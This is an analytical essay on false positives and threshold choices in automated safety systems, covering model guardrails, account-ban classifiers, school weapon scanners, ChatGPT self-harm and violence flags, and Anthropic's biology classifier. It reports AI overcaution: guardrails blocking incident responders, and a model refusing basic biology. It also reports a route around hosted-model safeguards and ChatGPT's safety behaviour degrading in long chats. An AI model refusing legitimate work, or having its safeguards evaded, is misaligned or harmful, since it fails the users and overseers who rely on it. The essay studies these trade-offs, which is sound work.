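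The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. They finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in the log left Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and vetting a capable model they can run themselves. It added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it passed its feedback to the providers.

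The guardrails correctly identified the blocked material as dangerous, but, as CTech points out, they lacked information about who had issued the commands, which system that person controlled and what authority they had. Raising the threshold until the responders' log got through would also have let through an attacker who submitted the same commands. Biologists whose legitimate questions trigger safeguards face a similar problem.

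The attack came from OpenAI's own models. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, explains that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. The attacking models therefore had looser restrictions than the hosted models the defenders tried.

Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, doubts that defenders can rely on asking a provider for special permission: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." His advice suits an emergency, when an hour's wait can matter, but it is less useful to a small organisation without the hardware or staff to run a large model.

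Others drew broader conclusions. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, saw no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng, an advocate of open models, argued that developers should emphasize responsible use more than making the tool itself safe, though he accepted that models should refuse some requests. One blocked investigation can't settle this because it shows a harm from guardrails but not how many attacks the same guardrails prevented.

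The extent of the harm is also uncertain. Hugging Face did not name the providers or say how much time its responders lost to the blocks. Its business depends on open models, and its chief executive has long opposed restricting them. Forlini describes one American model, while the company's own account refers to several. Still, the company had little reason to invent the problem, and its responders did work around it.

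### Medical photos and account bans

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed a painful swelling in his toddler's groin to keep track of it. When his wife called to arrange a video appointment, a nurse told her to send photos for the doctor to see beforehand. The father's phone copied his pictures to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material. Two days later Google disabled his account. He lost his emails, his contacts, the photos of his son's first years, and his phone number, which he needed to receive security codes for his accounts at other companies. *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (The New York Times, 2022) describes the case and calls the father Mark.

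Google had foreseen part of the problem. Its developers had also trained the classifier on harmless pictures so that it would not flag photos of babies in the bath, and it had consulted pediatricians to help its reviewers recognise medical conditions. But the photos did not show the nurse's request or the doctor's diagnosis. The journalist who reported the story saw the photos and found the decision to flag them understandable.

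Google rejected Mark's appeal within days, even though he had explained the infection. The police searched everything in his account and concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark sent Google their report, but Google still did not restore his account. In Houston, a second father lost his account over similar photos that same weekend. He cleared himself with the police by showing a detective his messages with the pediatrician, but he did not get his account back either.

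The company stood by both decisions. In Mark's case, its reviewers had seen no rash or redness and had found an older video in his account that they also considered problematic. The police had access to the same material and reached the opposite conclusion.

Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021, and most of those decisions may well have been right. But people wrongly accused of this crime have a strong reason to keep quiet, so there are probably more mistakes than complaints.

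Complaints about Meta became much more common a few years later. In *Angry, confused and worried about police*, BBC News reported in 2025 that more than 500 people had contacted it about bans from Instagram and Facebook, many of them for alleged child sexual exploitation. A former teacher in London lost his Instagram account in May, and the BBC understands that a human moderator upheld the ban in June. Instagram restored the account at the end of July, apologised and told him he had done nothing wrong, but banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about his case. A music producer in Calgary told CTV News that he had waited about 130 days for an answer to his appeal against a similar accusation.

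Sometimes a classifier lacks information about who controls an account. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026). Even if a classifier had judged the material correctly, the company would still have punished the wrong person.

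Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned the five accounts reporters asked about. That may be true, and better classifiers do help. But if staff made 1,000 mistakes on a set of cases, the new tools would still make 870.

### An alert that staff had already cancelled

On the evening of October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had just finished a bag of Doritos and put the empty bag in his pocket. He told The Baltimore Banner that police officers arrived, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, finding the empty bag.

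Omnilert, a program that scans school camera images for guns, sent an alert at 7:04 p.m. Within two minutes, two school safety officials and a police liaison reviewed the image and cancelled the alert, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The human review had worked, but the school's principal had not seen the cancellation, and at 7:17 reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first patrol arrived at 7:23.

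Fifteen people received the alert, most of them only for information. The principal opened it from a text message and enlarged the video on a phone. The Baltimore Banner reported that Maryland's inspector general for education found that zooming in this way could cause someone to miss the text cancelling the alert. The principal had also tried to reach the safety staff before learning of the cancellation. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's finding that the school district no longer controls what happens to an alert once the police are involved.

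Accounts differ on why the classifier mistook Allen for a person carrying a gun. Omnilert's maker said the lighting on the packet made it look like a gun. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified object near his hip.

The district had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. That is few alerts for a system with 9,500 cameras, but guns at schools are so rare that almost every alert is still false or harmless. Weeks after Allen's search, an Omnilert alert led police to search another school in the county, where they found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

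The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and train them twice a year. These changes address how people handled the alert but would not reduce the number of false alerts.

### Who receives the false flags

Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, noting that the software looks at objects and does not consider race or gender. But a classifier that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about one group than another. Comparing false alarm rates would be better evidence, and researchers have done this for text.

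In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that widely used hate-speech datasets linked features of African American English with toxicity. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar pattern in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), which reviews this research, describes a likely cause. When Sap and colleagues told labellers which dialect a tweet's writer was probably using, they became significantly less likely to call the tweet offensive. Some labellers had therefore made mistakes because they lacked this information, and the classifiers learned from those mistakes.

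*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) repeated the comparison on an older toxicity model, using 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The table shows the average scores.

| Category | African American English | Standard American English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.279 | 0.148 | 1.9 |
| Obscenity | 0.186 | 0.077 | 2.4 |
| Insult | 0.117 | 0.043 | 2.7 |
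| Identity hate | 0.046 | 0.005 | 8.7 |
| Threat | 0.008 | 0.006 | 1.3 |

At every threshold except the two extremes, the model flagged a larger share of the tweets in African American English. Raising the threshold could reduce the number of people affected, but no single threshold between the extremes would have treated the two groups alike.

The experiment probably overstates the bias, or at least can't measure it exactly. Ghimire assumed all 20,000 tweets were harmless, and a program guessed each one's dialect. The two samples also contained different tweets, so some of the gap may come from their content rather than their dialect. The ratio is largest for identity hate and smallest for threats, which suggests particular words contributed more than grammar.

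*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters of image generators on prompts in five English dialects. One filter wrongly blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English at a rate 28 points above the baseline. Spelling errors of a similar magnitude did not reproduce the effect, so unfamiliar text alone can't explain it. But the increase was close to zero for Indian English, and another filter missed slightly more of the harmful prompts when they were in dialect. Developers therefore can't assume that every dialect raises scores or that every filter errs in the same direction.

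Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, corrected a related finding by giving four language models sentences that were identical except for the group they mentioned, such as women, Muslims or immigrants. Most of the apparent differences in false positives between groups disappeared. They had come largely from reclaimed slurs, insults that members of a group use about themselves, which the test collection contained for only some of the groups.

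All four models scored above 95% for balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless items, but two of them still missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One model missed 30 such statements about women. For 22 of them, its stated reason was that the statement expressed personal dislike or was not aimed at a group, although it classified the same sentence as an attack on a group when it was about others. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that explicitly included sex did not eliminate the difference.

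Wang and Song varied the group that a sentence was about, not the writer's dialect, so their result does not overturn the 2019 findings. But it does show how easily differences in the test material can look like bias, and dialect studies should also compare sentences with the same meaning.

Unequal false positive rates also concentrate mistakes on some groups. Suppose a tenth of the 100 million people in the earlier example write in a dialect that has twice the false positive rate of other writing, while the overall rate stays at 0.1%. About 18,000 of the 100,000 daily mistakes then fall on that tenth.

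### What reviewers and appeals can correct

With 100,000 false flags a day and ten minutes to check each one, an operator who relies on human review would need about 2,100 reviewers working eight hours every day for the false flags alone.

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects American companies' reports of child abuse material, received 29.3 million in 2021 and had 40 analysts. That is about 2,000 reports per analyst per day, or 14 seconds each in an eight-hour shift. The analysts don't read them all. Most reports contain images the centre already knows, so the analysts concentrate on new images, where they might find a child in danger. This is a sensible use of their time, but a parent's medical photo is also new. The centre counted the sons of both fathers among the year's 4,260 potential new victims.

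Reviewers may also defer to the classifier. A moderator who receives an item marked as child abuse could read it with suspicion, and human reviewers upheld the flags against Mark and the London teacher. At Kenwood, however, reviewers overruled the classifier in two minutes. These cases can't show how often reviewers defer. To measure that, researchers would have to show some reviewers the flag and give others the same items without it.

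Deference may not be the main problem. Google's reviewers could not tell from the photos that a nurse had asked for them, however long they looked. The Houston detective quickly cleared the father after seeing the messages with the pediatrician. A careful reviewer can correct a classifier that misread its input, but needs more information when the input itself is ambiguous.

Appeals are useful because the accused person often knows that fact. In *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked Meta to let users explain their appeals in writing and to prioritise human review in edge cases. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reports that many people who commented on the case complained that decisions seemed automatic even on appeal. Mark's experience shows that a written explanation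 is not enough unless the company is willing to check it.

An automated appeal can work if the second system receives more information or makes different mistakes from the first. If it scores the same input in the same way, it will mostly repeat the first decision. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports early tests in which AI caught more than twice as many cases of adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. These results are good evidence for using a better classifier for the first decision, but they don't show how well AI handles appeals.

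More review can also harm people. In the Oversight Board case, the board agreed that Meta was right to ban an account that had threatened a journalist. But it criticised the company for failing to review two clear threats quickly, which left the journalist at risk. An operator that waits for a person to review a case before acting protects people like the London teacher, but leaves people like the journalist exposed for longer.

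Some harm happens too fast for any appeal. The police arrived at Kenwood nineteen minutes after the alert, which Allen did not know about. An apology could not undo the search, and he later went into therapy.

### Harm foreseen in number but aimed at no one

An operator that knows its traffic and its false positive rate can predict roughly how many harmless people it will wrong tomorrow, even though it cannot name any of them. Whether the operator is excused because it targets no one depends on more than its motives.

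The doctrine of double effect, a long tradition in moral philosophy, treats intended harm differently from harm that is only foreseen. An act with a bad side effect can be permissible if the act is not wrong in itself, the person aims only at the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is large enough to justify the bad. Scanning for child abuse material seems to meet these conditions. Mark's lost account did not help Google find any abused children. *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* (Jasper, 2022) describes the company's goal as preventing abuse while minimizing the risk of mistaken suspensions.

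Not scanning would also cause foreseeable harm, because some abused children would remain undiscovered. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studies content moderation, told The New York Times that false positives are inevitable among billions of images and that most people would probably accept the trade-off. Supporters of scanning could also argue that each user runs only a small risk and benefits from a safer service.

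The argument that everyone shares a small risk of false flags is weaker if the same people are flagged repeatedly because of their dialect or job. They bear the harm of a system that benefits everyone, and they had no say in where the operator set the threshold. The operator can't call this harm accidental merely because it doesn't know in advance who will be flagged, just as a builder who knows that his scaffolding will injure about ten workers a year can't call those injuries accidents.

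The operator influences how many mistakes occur and how much harm they do, because it chooses how much to spend on review and how severe the consequence of a flag is. A foreseen harm is hard to justify when a modest expense would have prevented it, however good the system's purpose. On this view, Google has a much better excuse for flagging the photos than for disabling Mark's entire account, including his phone service, before hearing from him.

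An operator's lack of intent to harm anyone in particular excuses it least when it is reviewing an identified person's case. Google was doing this once Mark sent in the police report. Restoring his account would not have weakened Google's search for abused children unless he was an abuser. At that point, Google could defend its decision only by arguing that it had judged Mark correctly, and it no longer mattered that it had never meant to harm an innocent person. Klonick accepts that some false positives are inevitable, but also argues that companies need a robust process for clearing innocent people and restoring their accounts.

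The providers whose models blocked Hugging Face's responders had a serious reason to block attack code, and they may not have expected a defender to send them 17,000 events from a live incident. They now know this can happen, so if the next responder meets the same block, the providers will have chosen to keep it.

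## What happened when operators moved the threshold

A threshold is the easiest part of a safety system to change, because nobody has to retrain a classifier or write a new definition. After serious failures, a school district in New York raised the sensitivity of its weapons scanners. OpenAI promised to tune ChatGPT's thresholds for harmful replies and relaxed its criteria for telling the police about a violent user. The effect each change could have depended on how the missed cases had scored.

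### Evolv's scanners in Utica

Evolv Express is a walk-through scanner that its maker sells as a faster alternative to metal detectors. According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), it uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects people carry. Software compares the results with the signatures of known weapons. Each school chooses a sensitivity level, and a higher sensitivity means a lower threshold.

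The school district in Utica, New York, bought the scanners for 13 schools in 2022. On October 31 that year, a student carried a knife through one of them at Proctor High School and stabbed another student several times. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, describes a seven-inch knife, while the BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* describes one more than nine inches long. The FTC alleges that school officials then increased the sensitivity, which raised the false alarm rate to 50%. That was double the earlier rate, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*, so the scanners had already been falsely flagging about a quarter of students.

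The 50% must be the share of harmless people who set off the scanner, not the share of alarms that were false. A scanner whose alarms were right half the time would be remarkably good. In Dorchester County, Maryland, Evolv's scanners produced 250 false alarms for every real one, so 99.6% of the alarms were false.

The Intercept's *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools* (2023) gives a different sequence of events. Earlier in October, a law enforcement officer had walked through a Utica scanner twice with his service revolver without setting it off. The district contacted Evolv, which told it to raise the sensitivity to the highest level. The scanner then flagged a seven-year-old's lunch box as a bomb, and on Halloween it missed the knife. If this account is right, the knife scored below the lowest threshold available to the district, but if the FTC's sequence is right, the higher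 setting might have caught it.

Evidence suggests that the scanner detects knives, but badly, although Brian Nolan, the district's superintendent, concluded that the system "was not designed to detect knives". Evolv's press releases listed knives among the weapons it could find, and its chief executive claimed that it had signatures for "all the large tactical knives". In a field test at an Ohio stadium, it caught 58% of knives, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*. Scanners in Rockford, Illinois, found five knives but repeatedly stopped students for carrying laptops. The scores for knives and ordinary belongings therefore overlap. The EFF, a digital rights group, quotes the FTC's complaint that the scanners detect only metal, and a school bag contains plenty of harmless metal.

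By a rough calculation, the higher setting could achieve little. Nobody has published the detection rate in Utica, so this assumes it was the 58% from the stadium, at the earlier false alarm rate of 25%. If the scores of students with and without knives follow normal curves of equal width, raising the false alarm rate to 50% increases detection to about 81%. Stopping the same number of extra students at random would raise it to 72%. In a school of 1,000 students where somebody brings a knife every day, the higher setting would catch one more knife about every four days, with roughly 1,090 extra false alarms for each. The stadium test included only 24 walk-throughs with large knives, so the true detection rate before the change could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%.

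Staff also have to check everyone who sets off the scanner. Evolv's chief executive claimed it could handle 1,000 students in 15 minutes. If half of them set it off and each check takes 30 seconds, the school needs about 17 people at the door to keep up, compared with eight or nine at a false alarm rate of 25%. With fewer staff, the checks have to be shorter. When false alarms slowed entry to schools in Hemet, California, an Evolv manager advised staff not to send students back through the scanner unless necessary, and told them they didn't need to work out what had set it off. In the calculation above, if hurried staff found only seven in ten of the knives in flagged bags, the school would catch slightly fewer knives than with careful checks at the lower sensitivity.

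False alarms also depend on what people carry. In a trial on the New York subway, the EFF reports, the scanners found 12 knives and no guns in 2,749 scans and gave 118 false alarms, a rate of about 4%, far below Utica's. The settings may have differed, but few subway passengers carry a school laptop, a binder and a metal water bottle together.

Some schools now remove harmless metal before the scan. The Granite district in Utah makes students put their laptops through a conveyor system, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. This can raise the ROC curve itself, because students without weapons score lower while a knife in a pocket scores the same. Evolv also recommended conveyor belts to schools, and a more sensitive setting introduced in 2023 to catch more knives. It acknowledged that the new setting would still miss some knives, cause more false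 alarms and possibly require more staff. The FTC objected that diverting items by hand makes the scanner more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to replace.

Utica replaced the scanners at Proctor with ten metal detectors, but it could not afford to replace those in its other 12 schools. Staff at those schools later found three more knives, each because somebody had reported it. One was a pocket knife, which Evolv may never have meant its scanners to detect, but another was seven inches long.

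In November 2024, the FTC accused Evolv of deceptively advertising that its scanner detected weapons and ignored harmless items. In effect, the FTC was accusing Evolv of advertising a combination of detection and false-alarm rates that its scanner could not reach at any threshold. The settlement, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), prohibits Evolv from making claims about detection or false alarms without reliable evidence. It also let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

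Evolv said that it disagreed with the FTC, that the inquiry concerned only "past marketing language", and that the agency had not challenged the fundamental effectiveness of its technology, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024). Evolv paid no penalty, and the right to cancel covered about 237 scanners, or 4% of those in use. The charges were about advertising, as Evolv said, but the complaint used missed weapons and false alarms to show that the advertising was misleading, so the settlement is not an endorsement of the scanner.

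Most schools seem to have kept their scanners, as the title of Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* suggests, and they may have good reasons. The Granite district called its scanners an "effective deterrent" and reported fewer weapons on campus after installing them. A scanner can deter students who overestimate what it detects, although the drop could have other causes. By August 2026 Evolv was also selling bag screening, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). Looking inside the bag separately provides information that no sensitivity setting can.

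TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes another school that switched off a different company's system because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns.

### ChatGPT and users in distress

ChatGPT is trained to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to direct the user to help, and classifiers block replies that break those rules. In an August 2025 post, OpenAI said it was tuning the classifiers' thresholds because some severe replies had got past them, but it did not say how those replies had scored. Without the scores, nobody outside the company can tell whether a small threshold change would have blocked them.

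On the day OpenAI published the post, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that April, sued the company. Their complaint lists the scores of Raine's messages, a level of detail that is rare in public discussions of safety systems. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the complaint at length. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. The table sorts them by score.

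| Score for self-harm | Flagged messages |
|---|---|
| Above 90% | 23 |
| Above 50%, up to 90% | 158 |
| 50% or lower | 196 |

If these figures are right, more than half of the flags were for scores of 50% or lower, so the threshold was already fairly low. Lowering it further would have added to the 377 flags. The complaint also alleges that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age.

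In its November 2025 defence, OpenAI said ChatGPT had told Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause his death, and that he told the chatbot he had shown significant risk factors for several years before using it. A count of flags can't establish whether ChatGPT contributed to his death, which is the lawsuit's central question.

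Both sides' numbers could be correct. If so, the system responded to Raine's messages, but its response changed little as his flags became more frequent. OpenAI's August post describes a team of human reviewers for users who plan to harm others. For users at risk of suicide, it describes what the chatbot itself does, such as giving a crisis line number, and says that OpenAI does not refer these cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. Under such a rule, a score of 95% may lead to no stronger a response than a score of 55%. The fix is to respond more strongly to high or rising scores.

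One such response could assess accounts rather than individual messages, for example by alerting a trained person whenever an account had ten flagged messages in a week. By the complaint's figures, this rule would have picked out Raine's account by the spring of 2025 with no change to the threshold for messages. It would also pick out some novelists and many other people in distress. Since OpenAI estimates that more than a million users a week show signs of suicide or self-harm, the operator would need either a large staff or a response mild enough to automate.

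The system failed differently on the last image Raine uploaded. The complaint says that the image scored 0% for self-harm risk, although the system had recognised signs of self-harm in earlier photographs. Even if the 0% was rounded down from something like 0.4%, a threshold low enough to flag it would probably flag a huge number of harmless images. The image would probably have alarmed a person, so the classifier seems to have misjudged it despite having enough information. Scoring the image together with the preceding months of conversation would have given the system a second chance to detect the risk.

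According to the complaint, this 0% score came from OpenAI's moderation endpoint. ChatGPT also uses other checks, so the image may have received other scores.

OpenAI's post acknowledges that another layer of protection, ChatGPT's safety training, can partly degrade as a conversation grows, so the model may correctly suggest a crisis line at first but give an answer that breaks its rules after many messages. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o, the model Raine used, almost entirely on single prompts, which would not reveal this problem. A classifier that checks each reply can catch bad replies that the training fails to prevent, and a stricter threshold makes sense there if those replies score reasonably high.

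For the sleepless user who feels invincible, OpenAI planned to update GPT-5 to explain the danger of going without sleep and recommend rest. It did not propose a threshold change. It later began estimating how many users show signs of psychosis or mania. The only measured improvement in the August post also came from a new model, GPT-5, which gave at least 25% fewer undesirable responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o.

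Raine's case is one of many. Before September 2026, people had filed more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October. If plaintiffs in these cases also obtain the scores, outsiders will be able to check whether weak responses to high scores are common or Raine's case was unusual.

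### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

The Decoder reports that over several days in June 2025, she had described scenarios involving gun violence. After the system flagged the account, about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the authorities, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026), and the company decided not to. A spokesperson later said the activity had not met the threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

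Two weeks after the attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that the company had made its criteria "more flexible" because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account to the police under the new criteria if the company discovered it today.

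The change could be in the level of risk that OpenAI requires or in what it accepts as evidence of risk. A hypothetical example has three accounts and an old rule that counts how many of three details a user has mentioned.

| Account | Details mentioned | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| A novelist working out a plot | Target, means and timing | Very low |
| An angry employee who names his boss and a weapon | Target and means | Moderate |
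| A user who has described shootings for days with growing excitement | None | High |

If the company requires all three details, it refers only the novelist. If it requires two, it also refers the employee but still misses the third user. To catch that user, it would have to require none and refer every account that reached its reviewers. A rule based on the reviewers' overall judgement ranks the third user first and the novelist last, which no threshold on the old count could do.

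OpenAI's reviewers never had to count details so mechanically, and the real change was probably a mixture of a lower threshold and a new definition of credible risk. A dozen employees debated the account, which suggests that it was close to the threshold and that a slightly lower one might have been enough. The rule OpenAI published in April 2026 also kept the words "imminent and credible". But the only change to the criteria that the letter explains concerns evidence, which looks more like a new definition of credible risk than a lower threshold for it. The chats would help settle this. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered their release in December 2026, in lawsuits by victims, families and the government of British Columbia.

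Either way, OpenAI's reviewers had the flagged conversations and could have decided differently without a new harm category or a better classifier. This makes Tumbler Ridge the strongest of the three cases for moving a threshold.

Comparing the harm of the two errors also favours a low threshold for referring users to the police. Suppose reviewers think there is a 5% chance that a user will carry out an attack. They should refer the user if a missed attack is more than 19 times as bad as a needless referral, and most people would say a school shooting is far worse than that. The main objection is that reviewers may be unable to tell a 5% risk from a 0.05% one. At 0.05%, they would call the police on about 2,000 people for every real attacker. Some of those visits could go badly, and people who fear one may stop talking about violent thoughts at all.

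O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the account is plausible, but the company already knew what the user had gone on to do when it made that statement. A fairer test would be to mix the June 2025 file with similar ones and give them to reviewers who do not know the outcome. According to the letter, OpenAI began refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", so the work may have started before the attack. New criteria do not apply to an account the company has already banned unless somebody reopens the file.

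The shooter also had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. Its system for finding banned users who return had missed the account, a failure to identify the user rather than a problem with the threshold for referral. OpenAI promised to improve this system and to periodically reassess its automated detection thresholds, although automated detection had worked on the first account.

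OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries received them, how many led to arrests, how many it had made in earlier quarters, or how many users or conversations they came from. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether the new criteria increased referrals or how many of the referrals involved someone dangerous. By contrast, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives exact figures for its reports of child exploitation, including 126,597 in the first half of 2026.

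OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports as evidence. One describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information on through Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on August 13, so the police arrested him around June 20, and his referral cannot be one of the 200 from the third quarter. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police had less information than OpenAI's reviewers, and the two may disagree about how clear a referral is.

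In October 2026, OpenAI also announced milder measures. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chatbot will give less detail about past attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Historians will lose some useful answers under this rule. But ending a chat is much less serious for a harmless user than a police visit, so OpenAI can reasonably set a lower threshold for it. The company plans to publish its first report in early 2027 on how well these safeguards work.

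### When a lower threshold is the right repair

The three cases contain six different failures, and only some of them called for a new threshold.

| What the system missed | Where it scored | What the operator did or planned | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The knife in Utica | Below the threshold, among ordinary belongings | Raised the sensitivity, and half of harmless students set off the scanner | Overlap |
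| Severe replies from ChatGPT | Too low, by an unknown amount | Tuned the thresholds | Threshold or score |
| Raine's flagged messages | Up to more than 90%, allegedly | Directed him to help more than 100 times, by its own account | Response |
| Raine's final image | 0%, allegedly | Promised to tune thresholds in general | Score |
| The sleepless user | Probably low, and correctly so | Planned to update the model | Missing category |
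| The Tumbler Ridge account | High enough for a ban and a debate about the police | Changed the criteria for referral | Definition, and perhaps threshold |

Lowering the threshold is the right fix when the missed cases score just below the old one, few harmless cases score in the same range, and the people who receive the extra flags can handle them. The Tumbler Ridge account probably met the first condition. OpenAI can also manage two referrals a day, though local police may not find that number manageable if many turn out to be harmless. In Utica, far too many harmless students scored in the same range as the knife. Each check takes only seconds, but staff check the same students every day and soon stop expecting to find anything. Lowering the threshold would not have helped with Raine's messages, which had already exceeded it.

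Operators can find out much of this before changing anything. Utica could have run its scanners at the higher setting for one morning, counted the alarms without stopping anyone for them, and had staff carry test knives through. OpenAI can apply its new criteria to accounts it reviewed in 2025 but did not refer to the police, and count how many more people it would have reported.

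## Redrawing categories and supplying missing facts

When harmful and harmless inputs get similar scores, the operator has to change what the score measures. It can redraw a category's boundary, add a category, score a larger unit or find out more about the person asking. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried all of these since late 2025.

### Claude Fable 5 and biology

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8, the weaker model, lacked the reasoning ability to complete high-risk requests.

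Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's tests had found that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. In biology, it is hard to tell a request's purpose from its subject. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Skilled attackers can therefore present a dangerous task as ordinary research. Anthropic released the model without a more precise classifier because waiting for one would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months.

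This choice was reasonable under the earlier rule for weighing errors, because a miss could be catastrophic, but it caused many false alarms. Constantin (2026), in *'Access versus catastrophe'*, reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task, and quotes an observer who joked in August that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed requests from blocked ones. Staff described harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the rules. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still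 go to an Opus model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, describes the 85% differently, as a drop in how often the classifier fires on *harmless* requests about basic biology and medicine. If those requests accounted for three-quarters of the times the classifier originally fired, and nothing else changed, the total fell by only 64%.

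Either way, the figure doesn't show how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Suppose the original classifier caught 99% of dangerous requests and flagged 80% of harmless biology questions. Cutting those false flags by 85% would leave 12% of the harmless questions flagged. If both groups' scores follow normal curves of equal width, an operator who got there only by raising the threshold would catch just 62% of dangerous requests. To make the same cut and still catch 99%, a new classifier would have to separate the two groups' average scores by 3.5 standard deviations instead of 1.5.

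The retraining suggests that Anthropic improved the ranking. The company says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement gives no detection rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 has sections on how well the hacking safeguards cover harms and resist attacks, but no equivalent sections for biology. Anthropic has published a detection rate for its nuclear weapons classifier, which caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts in a synthetic set of a few hundred, with no false positives.

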